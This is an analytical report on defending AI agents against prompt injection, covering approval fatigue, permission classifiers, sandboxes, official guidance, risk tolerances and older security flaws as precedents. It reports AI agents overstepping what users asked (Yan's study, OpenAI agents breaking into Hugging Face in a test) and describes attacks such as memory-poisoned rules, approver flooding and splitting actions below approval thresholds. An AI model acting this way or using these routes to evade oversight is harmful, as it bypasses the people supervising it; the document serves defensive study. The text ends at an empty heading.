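By default, Claude Code used to ask users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

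Approval rates this high look careless, but they are also what a careful person would produce if nearly all the requests were legitimate. Suppose a share $h$ of requests is hostile, the approver catches a share $c$ of those, and refuses a share $f$ of legitimate requests for ordinary reasons, such as a change of mind. The approval rate is

$$A = (1-h)(1-f) + h(1-c).$$

Suppose an employee receives 200 requests a day for 21 working days a month, and one of those 4,200 requests is hostile. An employee who refuses 3% of the legitimate requests will have an approval rate of 96.98% if they catch the hostile one and 97.00% if they approve it. That difference is too small to show whether an employee catches hostile requests.

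Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People do engage with some requests, although a rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted the work done differently. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a product should not treat it as a sign that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future.

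### One hostile request a month

The employee with 4,200 requests a month gets almost no practice at spotting attacks. If each request takes 15 seconds to check, they spend 50 minutes a day on confirmations, or 17.5 hours for each hostile request. On a day with no hostile requests, approving everything unread is as secure as reading carefully and saves most of that time. An employee who stops reading may not find out for months that this was a mistake.

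Even an employee who catches 90% of hostile requests has a 72% chance of approving at least one of the year's twelve. To have a 90% chance of approving none, they would need to catch more than 99%.

The employer cannot easily measure the catch rate from real attacks, because twelve a year is a tiny sample and an attack that the employee approves may leave no evidence. A better method is to plant harmless imitations of hostile requests and count how many the employees approve. If 100 employees each received one a month, the employer could estimate their overall catch rate to within about 10 percentage points after the first month. Each employee would see two suspicious requests among roughly 4,200 a month, so such requests would still be rare. The result would still depend on how closely the imitations resembled real attacks.

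### What people catch in experiments

Anthropic ran a test of this type with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

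These results are strong evidence that asking people to approve individual commands can fail badly, and the decline within sessions fits approval fatigue. People are probably more careful with their own work than the testers were, because the testers had no projects of their own to lose. The results also concern shell commands, which may be harder to judge than an email. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with its own classifier, which it says lets agents work longer without interruption.

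*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises research on older permission prompts as showing that displaying a request does not ensure people understand it, and that people pay less attention to warnings that keep reappearing. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar pattern in real work by comparing reviewers' early and late decisions on code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they put less effort into comments. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is a more likely explanation than learned trust in good agents, because approval of changes written by people fell over the same period and the waiting time for reviews grew.

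People can miss bad actions even when they are not tired. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied each action themselves. In the second group, a model let through the actions it classified as safe. The third group first set rules for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

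| | Asked about everything | Screened by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who had to decide on every action were fairly selective. Of these, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let the agent post publicly that they were travelling. Although more than a third of all the actions were unrequested, they still approved four in ten of the unrequested ones in a session of about 11 minutes. The agent in Yan's study overstepped on its own, with no attacker trying to make its requests look normal.

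Most surprisingly, people in the third group had fewer requests to answer but approved more of the bad ones. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decisions. This group is not strictly comparable with the others, because Yan recruited some of its members separately after the random assignment. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that fewer requests automatically lead to better decisions. All three groups reported similarly high feelings of control, so an employer cannot rely on asking staff whether they feel in charge.

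*VerificAgent* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Of 60 attempts to plant harmful rules in an agent's memory, 13 got past two automated filters, and human reviewers found and removed all 13. With so few cases, the reviewers' true miss rate could be as high as about 21%, but even that is far better than Anthropic's testers did. The reviewers had an easier job, because they were reading short rules in plain English during a routine check. One rule was never to ask before deleting old versions of files.

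### Fewer requests, and better chosen ones

A sandbox makes many requests unnecessary because it lets the agent work freely where it can do little harm. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code and reported that it reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. A similar reduction would leave the employee in the example with 32 requests a day. A single hostile request in a month would still be rare, at one in 672 instead of one in 4,200. The 84% figure doesn't measure whether people judged the remaining requests any better.

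Using severity alone to decide which actions need human approval may add little protection. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulated an agent whose actions were first checked against a fixed policy in ordinary code. Adding human approval for the most severe actions made no difference during attacks, because the policy had already blocked all of those actions. The remaining harm came from less severe actions that the policy permitted, such as an allowed email containing a phishing link. Asking for approval of these actions when untrusted content had influenced them reduced the average harm under one type of attack from 0.69 to 0.21 on a ten-point scale. The system could then ask about fewer of the other actions, which cut the number of requests by a third with almost no change in harm. The approvers were also simulated, and harm rose when they were simulated as tired.

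This suggests that the mail assistant should ask for confirmation when a stranger's text has influenced the recipient, the attachment or the message. CaMeL's labels could show when that has happened. The assistant would not need to ask before sending a known colleague a reply that the employee had dictated. This approach would work well for occasional requests but less well for an instruction like "deal with the routine mail", where strangers' text influences nearly everything.

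Another option is to let software answer most of the requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the documents the agent has read, so injected text cannot reach it directly. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic writes that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. It also says it has put most of its engineering effort into containment, which limits what an agent can do regardless of what anyone approves.

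### Previews generated by code

If the model writes the confirmation request, the employee may approve an action that differs from the description. Ordinary code can prevent this by building the request from the tool call itself. For an email, the code would show the actual recipient, whether the address is outside the company, and the attachment with its confidentiality label. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes this type of preview for browser agents, built from data the software has verified.

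An accurate preview can still fail if the action changes after the employee clicks. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) therefore ties the approval to the exact effect the employee saw. If the employee approves sending the delivery schedule to one supplier, the approval does not cover a different attachment or address. The paper also considers attackers who flood the approver with requests, or split one large action into several that each fall below the approval threshold.

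Neither design has been tested on people; both papers used simulated approvers. *The Verifiable Action Card* lists a study of people's catch rates and fatigue as future work. The designs should help a lot with the first condition, that the person sees the real action, because ordinary code can guarantee that the display matches what happens. They help less with the other conditions. An employee who does not know that the price list is confidential may approve an accurate preview, and one who has stopped reading the previews will approve any request. Tang and colleagues suggest that a request should also show what the agent inspected and which options it considered, but warn that too much detail would overload the user.

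### Delays and reversible actions

Mitchell and colleagues recommend "strategic points of friction", where the software slows people down so that they think before approving. They base this on research into human attention but did not test it. For the employee with 200 requests a day, a five-second delay before the "approve" button works would take up about 17 minutes a day, and people might learn to wait and then click. A delay is easier to justify for a few unusual actions, such as sending a confidential file to a new address.

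Delaying the action itself, for example by briefly holding outgoing mail, gives the employee time to change their mind after approving it. The employer could also keep deleted files for a month. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action, which would help people focus on actions they cannot undo. Being able to undo an action offers little protection against leaks, though, and keeping deleted files only helps if someone notices the deletion in time.

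### A second approver

For the most serious actions, the employer could require approval from two people. If each approver caught 13.6% of hostile requests, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%. If each caught 90%, they would catch 99%. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both see the same misleading file name and each may assume the other has checked.

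According to Anthropic's figures, having both a person and a classifier check each request would have caught 89.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed (5%), but about 15% of those it blocked, so the two tended to fail on the same commands.

A second approver therefore helps most when they have information that the first one lacks. If an agent proposes a payment to a new account, a colleague in finance could phone the supplier on a number already in the company's records, without relying on anything the agent wrote. The call takes several minutes, so this would be practical for a few payments a week but not for 200 requests a day.

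## Advice not to use language models where the damage would be severe

Every control described so far leaves some chance that an injection succeeds. If an organisation could not bear the result, its only remaining option is not to give the task to a language model, which risk managers call risk avoidance. David C writes in his post for the NCSC that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". Other government bodies are firmer, but they restrict different things.

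### What each body rules out

Under recommendation 9 (R9) of ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), organisations must configure an AI system so that it cannot automatically carry out critical actions on their information systems. ANSSI's examples include banking transactions, publishing content, actions that physically affect people, reconfiguring a network and creating privileged users. A model may still take part in these if a person validates the action. R9 therefore has the weaknesses of human confirmation, including approval fatigue.

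The strongest wording concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as dams, water treatment plants and traffic signals. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries issued voluntary joint guidance for the owners of such equipment. The guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. It also advises owners to check whether an established technology already meets the need, and to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

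ANSSI and the nine agencies justify these limits mainly on the grounds that models behave unpredictably and sometimes invent facts. Prompt injection is a secondary reason. ANSSI refers back to R9 when it warns about feeding received emails and web pages to a model, and CISA and its partners list injection among the cyber risks. If models improve enough that they almost never make mistakes on ordinary input, that would largely resolve the concern about reliability, but an attacker might still be able to take control of them.

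The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 has the widest scope. In the introduction, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In the conclusion, they give softer advice, which is to begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents incrementally.

### A permanent limit or a starting point

Some readers have understood the Five Eyes advice as limiting agents to low-risk tasks, and others as advice to start with those tasks. The NCSC's post about the guidance, which New Business republished, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* describes low-risk work as a first stage, before organisations expand to more critical applications. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate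 (2026) also described lower-risk uses as a starting point, with agents gaining more autonomy as confidence grows.

Suppose a hospital tries the mail assistant on its catering department's mail for a year without an incident. If the advice is a permanent limit, the result does not justify giving the assistant access to patient records. If the advice is a starting point, the hospital might think it can now extend the assistant's access. But the trial is poor evidence that patient records would be safe, because few attackers would bother to target catering mail. Trial periods are much better at revealing ordinary mistakes than at revealing what an attacker would do once there was something worth stealing.

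### Restrictions on OpenClaw

In early 2026, authorities in the Netherlands and China acted against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that users give full access to their computer, including email and files. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse* reports that the Dutch data protection authority issued a formal warning on 12 February. According to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor grote beveiligingsrisico's bij AI-agents*, the authority called on people and organisations not to use OpenClaw or similar agents on systems that hold privacy-sensitive or confidential data. The authority cited hidden commands in websites, emails and chats, as well as malware in many of the available plug-ins and flaws that let attackers take over a whole system remotely.

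A month later, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* adds that the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance.

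The Dutch advice depends on what data the computer holds, so a company could still run the agent on a spare computer with nothing confidential on it. Compliance with the Chinese notices is easier to check because they depend on the device, and an inspector needs to know only whether the software is installed. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* was milder and passed on experts' advice to run the agent in isolation.

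### The mail assistant in a bakery and in a hospital

An organisation can apply the advice in four steps. It identifies the worst action the assistant has permission to take, estimates the loss, checks whether anyone could reverse the action, and compares the result with a tolerance it wrote down beforehand. The table shows these steps for two mail assistants, using invented figures. A bakery's assistant can answer customers, change their orders and buy ingredients on account. A hospital's assistant can search patient records and reply to patients.

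| Step | Bakery | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Worst permitted action | Cancels Saturday's orders and buys £2,000 of unwanted ingredients | Sends 20,000 patient records to an outsider, or tells a patient to stop taking a medicine |
| Estimated loss | £3,500, including lost sales | £2 million for the leak, at £100 a record; injury or death from the false advice |
| Reversible? | Mostly, if someone notices before baking starts | No |
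| Stated tolerance | A single loss of £5,000 | No records to outsiders, and no medical advice without a clinician |
| Decision | Use the assistant | Do not give it this task |

The hospital can decide without estimating how likely an attack is, because a single successful attack would do more harm than it can tolerate. It could still use an assistant for catering mail if the assistant cannot reach the records. It could handle requests to move appointments with a web form that lists free times, which would need no model. The Five Eyes agencies similarly suggest that organisations consider simplifying or eliminating a repetitive process before automating it with an agent.

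The table understates the bakery's risk because it leaves out the emails customers send about allergies. If an injection in one email makes the assistant drop a nut allergy from another customer's order, someone could die. The assistant can do this with only the access it needs to turn emails into orders. The bakery should take allergy details through a form that passes them unchanged to the baker, or have a person read the emails about allergies. The advice has to apply to each task, because a small business with little to steal can have a task as dangerous as one in a hospital.

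### Nobody says how much risk is too much

The hospital and the bakery had to choose their own tolerances, and the official advice would not have helped them much. David C leaves the decision to the system's owner. ANSSI's R9 lists banking transactions as critical but does not specify whether a £20 refund counts. The Five Eyes agencies' scheme for classifying actions does not define where low risk ends. CISA and its partners tell owners to set thresholds for switching back to systems without AI, but let them choose the values.

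CISA and its partners present a fictional assessment in which a company considers using AI to predict failures in an industrial generator. The company wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but it sets no figure for the loss it would accept. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. It omits the more serious risk that the system misses a failure and the generator breaks down.

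A single monetary threshold would not work for every organisation, since a £5,000 loss could close a bakery but go unnoticed in a hospital's accounts. Governments could instead name some outcomes that no organisation should accept from an unsupervised model, as ANSSI partly does. They could also require organisations to state in writing, before deployment, how much risk they will accept. Without that requirement, the employer in the ETSI example can decide after the tests that whatever risk remains is acceptable.

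### Switching off the risky functions

An organisation can also use a language model for only part of a task. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes four levels of autonomy for scheduling a meeting. At the first, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it schedules the meeting itself, and at the fourth it also reschedules when people's availability changes. The guide recommends running each agent at a clearly labelled permission level, such as "read only" or "draft only", and making read-only access the default where possible.

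A draft-only mode removes the mail assistant's ability to send files to outsiders. If the assistant has no access to the sending function, this is stronger than a confirmation request, because the employee has to open the draft and send it themselves. An employee in a hurry may still send a bad draft without reading it.

The label also has to match what the software does. In one of the Canadian guide's illustrative cases, a customer-service agent runs in draft-only mode and cannot change the status of a ticket. During a busy period it nevertheless triggers closures, because some actions in the ticketing system close a ticket automatically. Staff get an alert and reopen the tickets. The guide presents this as a success for its safeguards, but the alert and the reopening only corrected the closures after draft-only mode had failed to prevent them. Before relying on such a mode, a buyer should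 test every permitted function for side effects.

The advice for operational technology is more robust. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system lasting access back in. An attacker who controls the model can then produce a false maintenance forecast but cannot use that connection to open a valve. Some equipment now comes with AI built in, so an owner who doesn't ask may acquire a model without deciding to use one. The agencies therefore also advise owners to negotiate control over when AI features are on or off.

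An organization can realistically switch a model off only if its work can continue without it. ANSSI recommends in R15 having a way to meet business needs without the AI system, and CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work manually. A hospital that dismissed its secretaries after installing an assistant could find it very hard to turn the assistant off when researchers announced a new attack.

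### Whether organisations follow the advice

The Five Eyes guidance contains evidence that many organisations do not follow this advice. It opens by saying that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, and support "mission-critical capabilities". On the same page, the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks. They don't say how many agents are used this way, and some may do minor work inside important organisations, but supporting a mission-critical capability is hard to describe as low-risk.

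The Chinese notices provide similar evidence. Bloomberg Law reports that several recipients had to tell their superiors if they had already installed OpenClaw, so that the software could be checked for security and possibly removed. The authorities evidently expected to find some installations. By contrast, OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) reports that major technology companies, including Meta, banned the agent internally, but this comes from an AI-generated summary and deserves little weight. None of this evidence shows what share of organisations keep agents away from high-risk tasks.

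### Competitors, unknown probabilities and the cost of refusing

Competition helps explain why an organisation might ignore the advice. Suppose a private clinic refuses to connect an assistant to patient records, while its rivals do so and answer patients faster. If each rival has a 5% chance of a serious leak in any year, about 60% of them will go ten years without one. Their managers will seem to have judged the risk well, and the cautious clinic may have lost patients to them. A rule that covers every clinic removes this disadvantage, which voluntary advice cannot do.

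Governments face similar pressure. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that government agencies in cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi were offering multimillion-yuan subsidies to start-ups that build on OpenClaw, while other authorities were keeping it off office computers. A country can encourage start-ups to experiment and still protect its banks, but the subsidies make such agents more likely to spread.

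Another objection is that the people who own a risk cannot estimate its probability. They can, however, calculate how low it would have to be. If the hospital's assistant saves $B$ in staff time each year and a leak costs $L$, the assistant pays for itself on average only if the annual probability of a leak, $q$, satisfies

$$q < \frac{B}{L}.$$

With savings of £30,000 and a loss of £2 million, $q$ must be below 1.5% for the savings to exceed the expected loss. If each serious attempt has a 1% chance of success, two independent attempts in a year bring $q$ to 1.99%. The hospital cannot know that fewer than two people will try. The Five Eyes agencies say that gaps in current methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, so a supplier's test results would not settle whether $q$ is below 1.5%.

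The hospital could ignore probability and judge only by the worst case, as it did in the table. But if it applied that standard to everything, it would have to ban ordinary email, since an employee could also send 20,000 records to a stranger. Hospitals accept that risk partly because they have decades of experience with it. The worst case is a good reason to refuse a new and poorly understood risk, but a hospital would need to revisit the decision as evidence accumulates.

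Refusing to use a language model also has drawbacks. In its July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI and called agents a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders. The Government of Canada wants its departments to avoid underuse as well as misuse. In the hospital, a patient may report a dangerous symptom in an email that nobody opens until Monday. A model that flagged the message on Saturday could save a life, so the hospital should compare the assistant with its present service rather than a perfect one.

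In this example, a narrower assistant would be better than the original one. The model could read each message separately and only move urgent ones up the queue for a nurse, unable to answer, delete or hide any message. An injection could then get its own message read early, which the hospital can easily tolerate. The model would still miss some urgent messages, so the nurse would have to read the rest of the queue as before.

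## How standards treated earlier security flaws without a complete fix

Organisations had faced other hard-to-fix security flaws for years before anyone attacked a language model. For four of them, the table shows whether engineers could remove the flaw completely, what standards and official guidance required or recommended in the meantime, and what seems to have reduced the harm.

| Flaw | Complete fix in principle? | What standards and guidance asked for | What seems to have reduced the harm |
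|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Yes | Secure coding, code review, web filters | Tools that separate commands from data by default |
| Memory-safety errors | Mostly | Patching, then safer programming languages | Writing new code in those languages |
| Malicious software | Not by detection | Anti-malware software or lists of approved programs | Updates, and limits on what downloaded files can do |
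| Phishing | Only for stolen login details | Training, filtering, then stronger authentication | Logins that work only on the genuine site |

### SQL injection and the 2024 alert

Jeff Forristal described SQL injection in the online magazine *Phrack* in December 1998. MySQL, a popular database, added prepared statements, its form of the parameterised query, in 2004. Yet on 25 March 2024, CISA (2024) and the FBI issued an alert urging manufacturers to eliminate the flaw, which criminals had exploited in a file-transfer product made by Progress. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites a count by the security company Emsisoft, which found that the attack had affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people.

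PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, required developers to guard against injection flaws, including SQL injection. From 2008, it also required companies to protect public web applications either by reviewing them for vulnerabilities or by installing a web application firewall, which filters incoming traffic for signs of attack. A review can lead developers to remove the flaw, while a firewall leaves it in place and tries to block attempts to exploit it. Since March 2025, the standard has required an automated filter of this kind even when companies review their applications.

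In the alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), CISA and the FBI call input sanitisation brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass, and tell manufacturers to use parameterised queries instead. ETSI's AI standard requires sanitisation, but ETSI had no stronger measure comparable to parameterised queries to offer for a model that reads email.

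### Is SQL injection now rare?

In his post for the NCSC, David C wrote that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is "now rarely seen in websites". MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* seems to contradict him, because it ranks SQL injection second, up from third the year before. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights*, the number of published SQL injection vulnerabilities grew by almost 1,000 in a year.

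However, the number of published vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how many websites have the flaw. The public register mainly covers software that other people install, so a flaw in one company's own website usually doesn't appear there. The count also depends on who is looking for flaws. The Stack reports that Patchstack, a company that specialises in plug-ins for the WordPress website software, registered 7,007 of the record 48,185 vulnerabilities published in 2025. GCVE lists 28,869 vulnerabilities under SQL injection, including one from January 2026 in a small school-management program. The flaw also still occurs in serious products such as ERPNext, a business management system, where a vulnerability GCVE listed in September 2026 let users with low privileges extract data.

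The pattern of known attacks differs from that of the raw counts. The table combines security researcher Helme's (2026) count of published vulnerabilities with MITRE's figures for vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The two sets of records do not match exactly, so the last column is approximate.

| Weakness | Published | Known exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 3,758 | 4 | 1 in 940 |
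| Cross-site scripting | 7,303 | 7 | 1 in 1,040 |
| Operating-system command injection | 748 | 20 | 1 in 37 |
| Use after free (a memory error) | 642 | 14 | 1 in 46 |

SQL injection is not in the top ten of MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, which ranks weaknesses by known exploitation. MITRE warns that some flaws are easier than others to find with code-scanning tools, and that exploitation of some is harder to detect. A single exploited flaw can also do great damage, as happened in the file-transfer attacks.

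OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications, describes SQL injection as "low frequency/high impact". heise online's *Awareness for Web Security* likewise describes it as much less widespread than in the 1990s and 2000s. David C's statement therefore fairly describes the typical website, but the flaw has not disappeared from software.

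Command injection shows that a known fix may not solve a security problem by itself. The attack exploits programs that paste a user's input into a command for the operating system. CISA (2024) says developers have long been able to prevent it by separating the input from the command, yet it leads MITRE's list of exploited weaknesses. CISA and the FBI issued an alert about it in July 2024, after attackers used it to take over devices at the edge of companies' networks.

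### Memory-safety errors

Programs written in C and C++ manage their own memory, and mistakes are easy to make. A program may write past the end of the space reserved for some data (a buffer overflow) or keep using memory after releasing it. An attacker who controls what the program writes can often make it run code they choose.

Google (2024) divides the industry's response into generations. Companies first patched each flaw after someone found it, then added mitigations that make flaws harder to exploit, such as stack canaries. A canary is a secret number that a program stores next to the address it will return to after finishing a function. An overflow that changes the address usually changes the number too, so the program checks the number and stops if it is wrong. An attacker who has learned the number can write it back and pass the check.

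Later, developers began searching for flaws by feeding programs unexpected inputs, a method called fuzzing. Google's free fuzzing service helped find and fix more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects (Google, 2024). Researchers still find vulnerabilities in heavily fuzzed code.

Hardware also helps, but does not solve the problem. ARM's Memory Tagging Extension gives each piece of memory and each pointer one of 16 tags and blocks access when the tags differ. If the tags are random, a stray pointer has about a 1 in 16 chance of matching. This makes the feature a strong obstacle, but David C overstates its protection by listing it among the mitigations that enforce a separation between data and instructions, which parameterised queries do without relying on chance.

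Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent most of these errors by checking code before or while it runs. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued an advisory in 2022 urging organisations to use them where possible. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), which announces a joint guide with the NSA, calls them the "most comprehensive mitigation" for these flaws. However, according to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*, the guide also describes other languages as "practical necessities" in some places, including older systems.

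The best measured results come from Android. Google began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. That share fell to 24% in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it was below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 according to ThreatDown, and Google projected 36 for 2024.

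Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. The number of vulnerabilities fell anyway because most of them are in new code, and developers gradually find and fix those in old code. If the average vulnerability survives for $\lambda$ years, the density of vulnerabilities in code of age $t$ is

$$d(t) = d(0)\,e^{-t/\lambda}.$$

Google's simulation assumed that vulnerabilities have an average lifetime of 2.5 years. Under that assumption, five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. A company can therefore make rapid progress without rewriting all its code, as long as it stops adding new unsafe code.

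Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 0.2 for Rust. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is still only about 1.1. The comparison is probably somewhat biased towards Rust, because people have had less time to search its code for flaws. Google fixed the one Rust flaw before release. A hardened memory allocator had also made it impossible to exploit, so this older kind of mitigation was still useful after the change of language.

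The guarantee also depends on code that the compiler cannot fully check. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found memory errors in Rust's standard library. In some cases, a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger them. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) explains that much of the library uses unsafe code beneath its safe functions, and that this code sometimes relied on other components to behave correctly when they might not.

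When replacing all the old code is unrealistic, developers can start with the part most exposed to outsiders. In *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*, Jacobs describes phone modem software with tens of megabytes of code, mostly in C and C++. Google replaced only the component that interprets DNS messages, which translate internet names into addresses, and added about 371 kilobytes of Rust. The Rust code now processes malicious DNS messages first, but the rest of the modem has the same risks as before.

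### Malicious software and Cohen's proof

Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984) contains a short proof that perfect virus detection is impossible. Suppose someone has a detector, $D$, that correctly decides whether any given program is a virus. An attacker can then write a program, $P$, that does the following:

1. It runs $D$ on a copy of itself.
2. If $D$ classifies $P$ as a virus, $P$ stops without doing anything.
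3. If $D$ classifies $P$ as harmless, $P$ infects other programs.

Whichever answer $D$ gives about $P$ is wrong, so no detector can be right about every program. The proof does not rule out very good detectors. A detector could even miss nothing by flagging every program, but that would make the computer useless.

Standards still require protection against malware, but in terms that organisations can meet. PCI DSS requires anti-malware software that detects all *known* types of malware, updates automatically and keeps logs. Companies may leave it off systems they judge not to be at risk, but must review that judgement periodically. Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed certification scheme, accepts either anti-malware software or a list of approved applications, with all others blocked. The approved list avoids Cohen's problem because the computer does not have to decide whether an unknown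 program is malicious. Both schemes also require timely security updates and restricted user accounts, among other measures, so a missed virus should do less damage.

Organisations adopt these requirements together, so it is difficult to measure how much each one has helped. The effect of one change to a default setting is easier to see. Criminals often sent Office documents containing macros, which are small programs that run inside a document. In 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet, whether or not they looked malicious. Proofpoint, an email security company, reported that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, as Microsoft announced and prepared these restrictions. Many attackers switched to other types of file, so the total harm will have fallen by less. The rule resembles the one David C endorsed for language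 models, because it gives a document from a stranger fewer privileges than one from a colleague.

### Phishing

A phishing message tricks someone into giving away a password, paying a criminal or running a malicious program. Standards and guidance have long recommended awareness training and email filters. PCI DSS now requires both training that covers phishing and automated protection against it.

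Phishing training has shown little measured benefit. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues followed about 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation through ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Trained employees had an average failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained employees. The study covers one organisation and common forms of training, so a better course might do more, but the result gives little reason to rely on training as the main defence.

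Stronger authentication worked better because it does not require the employee to notice the fake site. When an employee registers a security key or a passkey, their device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site and keeps one secret. When the employee logs in, the site sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the web address the browser is connected to. A fake site has a different address, so it can't obtain a signature that the genuine site will accept. A code sent by text message offers less protection, because the employee can type it into the fake site and the attacker can use it immediately.

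Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it made security keys compulsory in early 2017. The result is self-reported, but it is far better than any published result from training. In January 2022, the US Office of Management and Budget ordered federal agencies to require phishing-resistant authentication for their staff. Such authentication doesn't prevent an employee from paying a fake invoice, because the employee logs in to the real bank and makes the payment willingly.

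### Where prompt injection fits

Design changes removed most of the risk from SQL injection in products that use parameterised queries, from memory errors in new code, and from stolen passwords at sites that require security keys. These changes work without anyone having to recognise an attack. By contrast, organisations still manage malware and payment fraud with layers of protection and limits on the damage.

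For now, prompt injection in a general-purpose assistant belongs with malware and payment fraud, because such a model has no equivalent of the parameterised query. Designs like CaMeL can move some applications closer to the other group, but they make those applications somewhat less useful. If a standards body copied the SQL injection alert and told manufacturers to eliminate the entire class of flaw, many could comply only by withdrawing their products.

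The malware comparison has its own weaknesses. Once a security company has seen a malicious file, its software can recognise exact copies on millions of computers with almost no false alarms. Attackers do disguise their files, but rewording an email is easier. An employer can list the programs its staff may run, but not every sentence they may receive. It can still list what the assistant may do, such as which addresses it may write to, so approved lists are a better precedent for limiting actions than for filtering mail.

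Android's progress on memory safety may not fully carry over to prompt injection. Old code becomes safer because it contains a limited number of errors and people keep fixing them. The number of possible injections is unlimited, and a new model may respond to wordings that its predecessor ignored. The ordinary software around the model, such as the link filter that failed in EchoLeak, should still become safer with age. The modem example is also a useful precedent, because Google protected the component that reads strangers' data without waiting for a way to secure everything else.

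Phishing is the closest match to prompt injection, since both use ordinary language to misdirect a person or system with authority. An employee who logs in with a security key has no password to reveal, and a proxy can similarly hide credentials from an agent. But most injections make the assistant use its own valid access, as a fraudster persuades an employee to make a payment. Companies handle payment fraud with spending limits, approved payees and phone calls to known numbers, and these are the phishing defences that apply best to agents.

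### What changed practice

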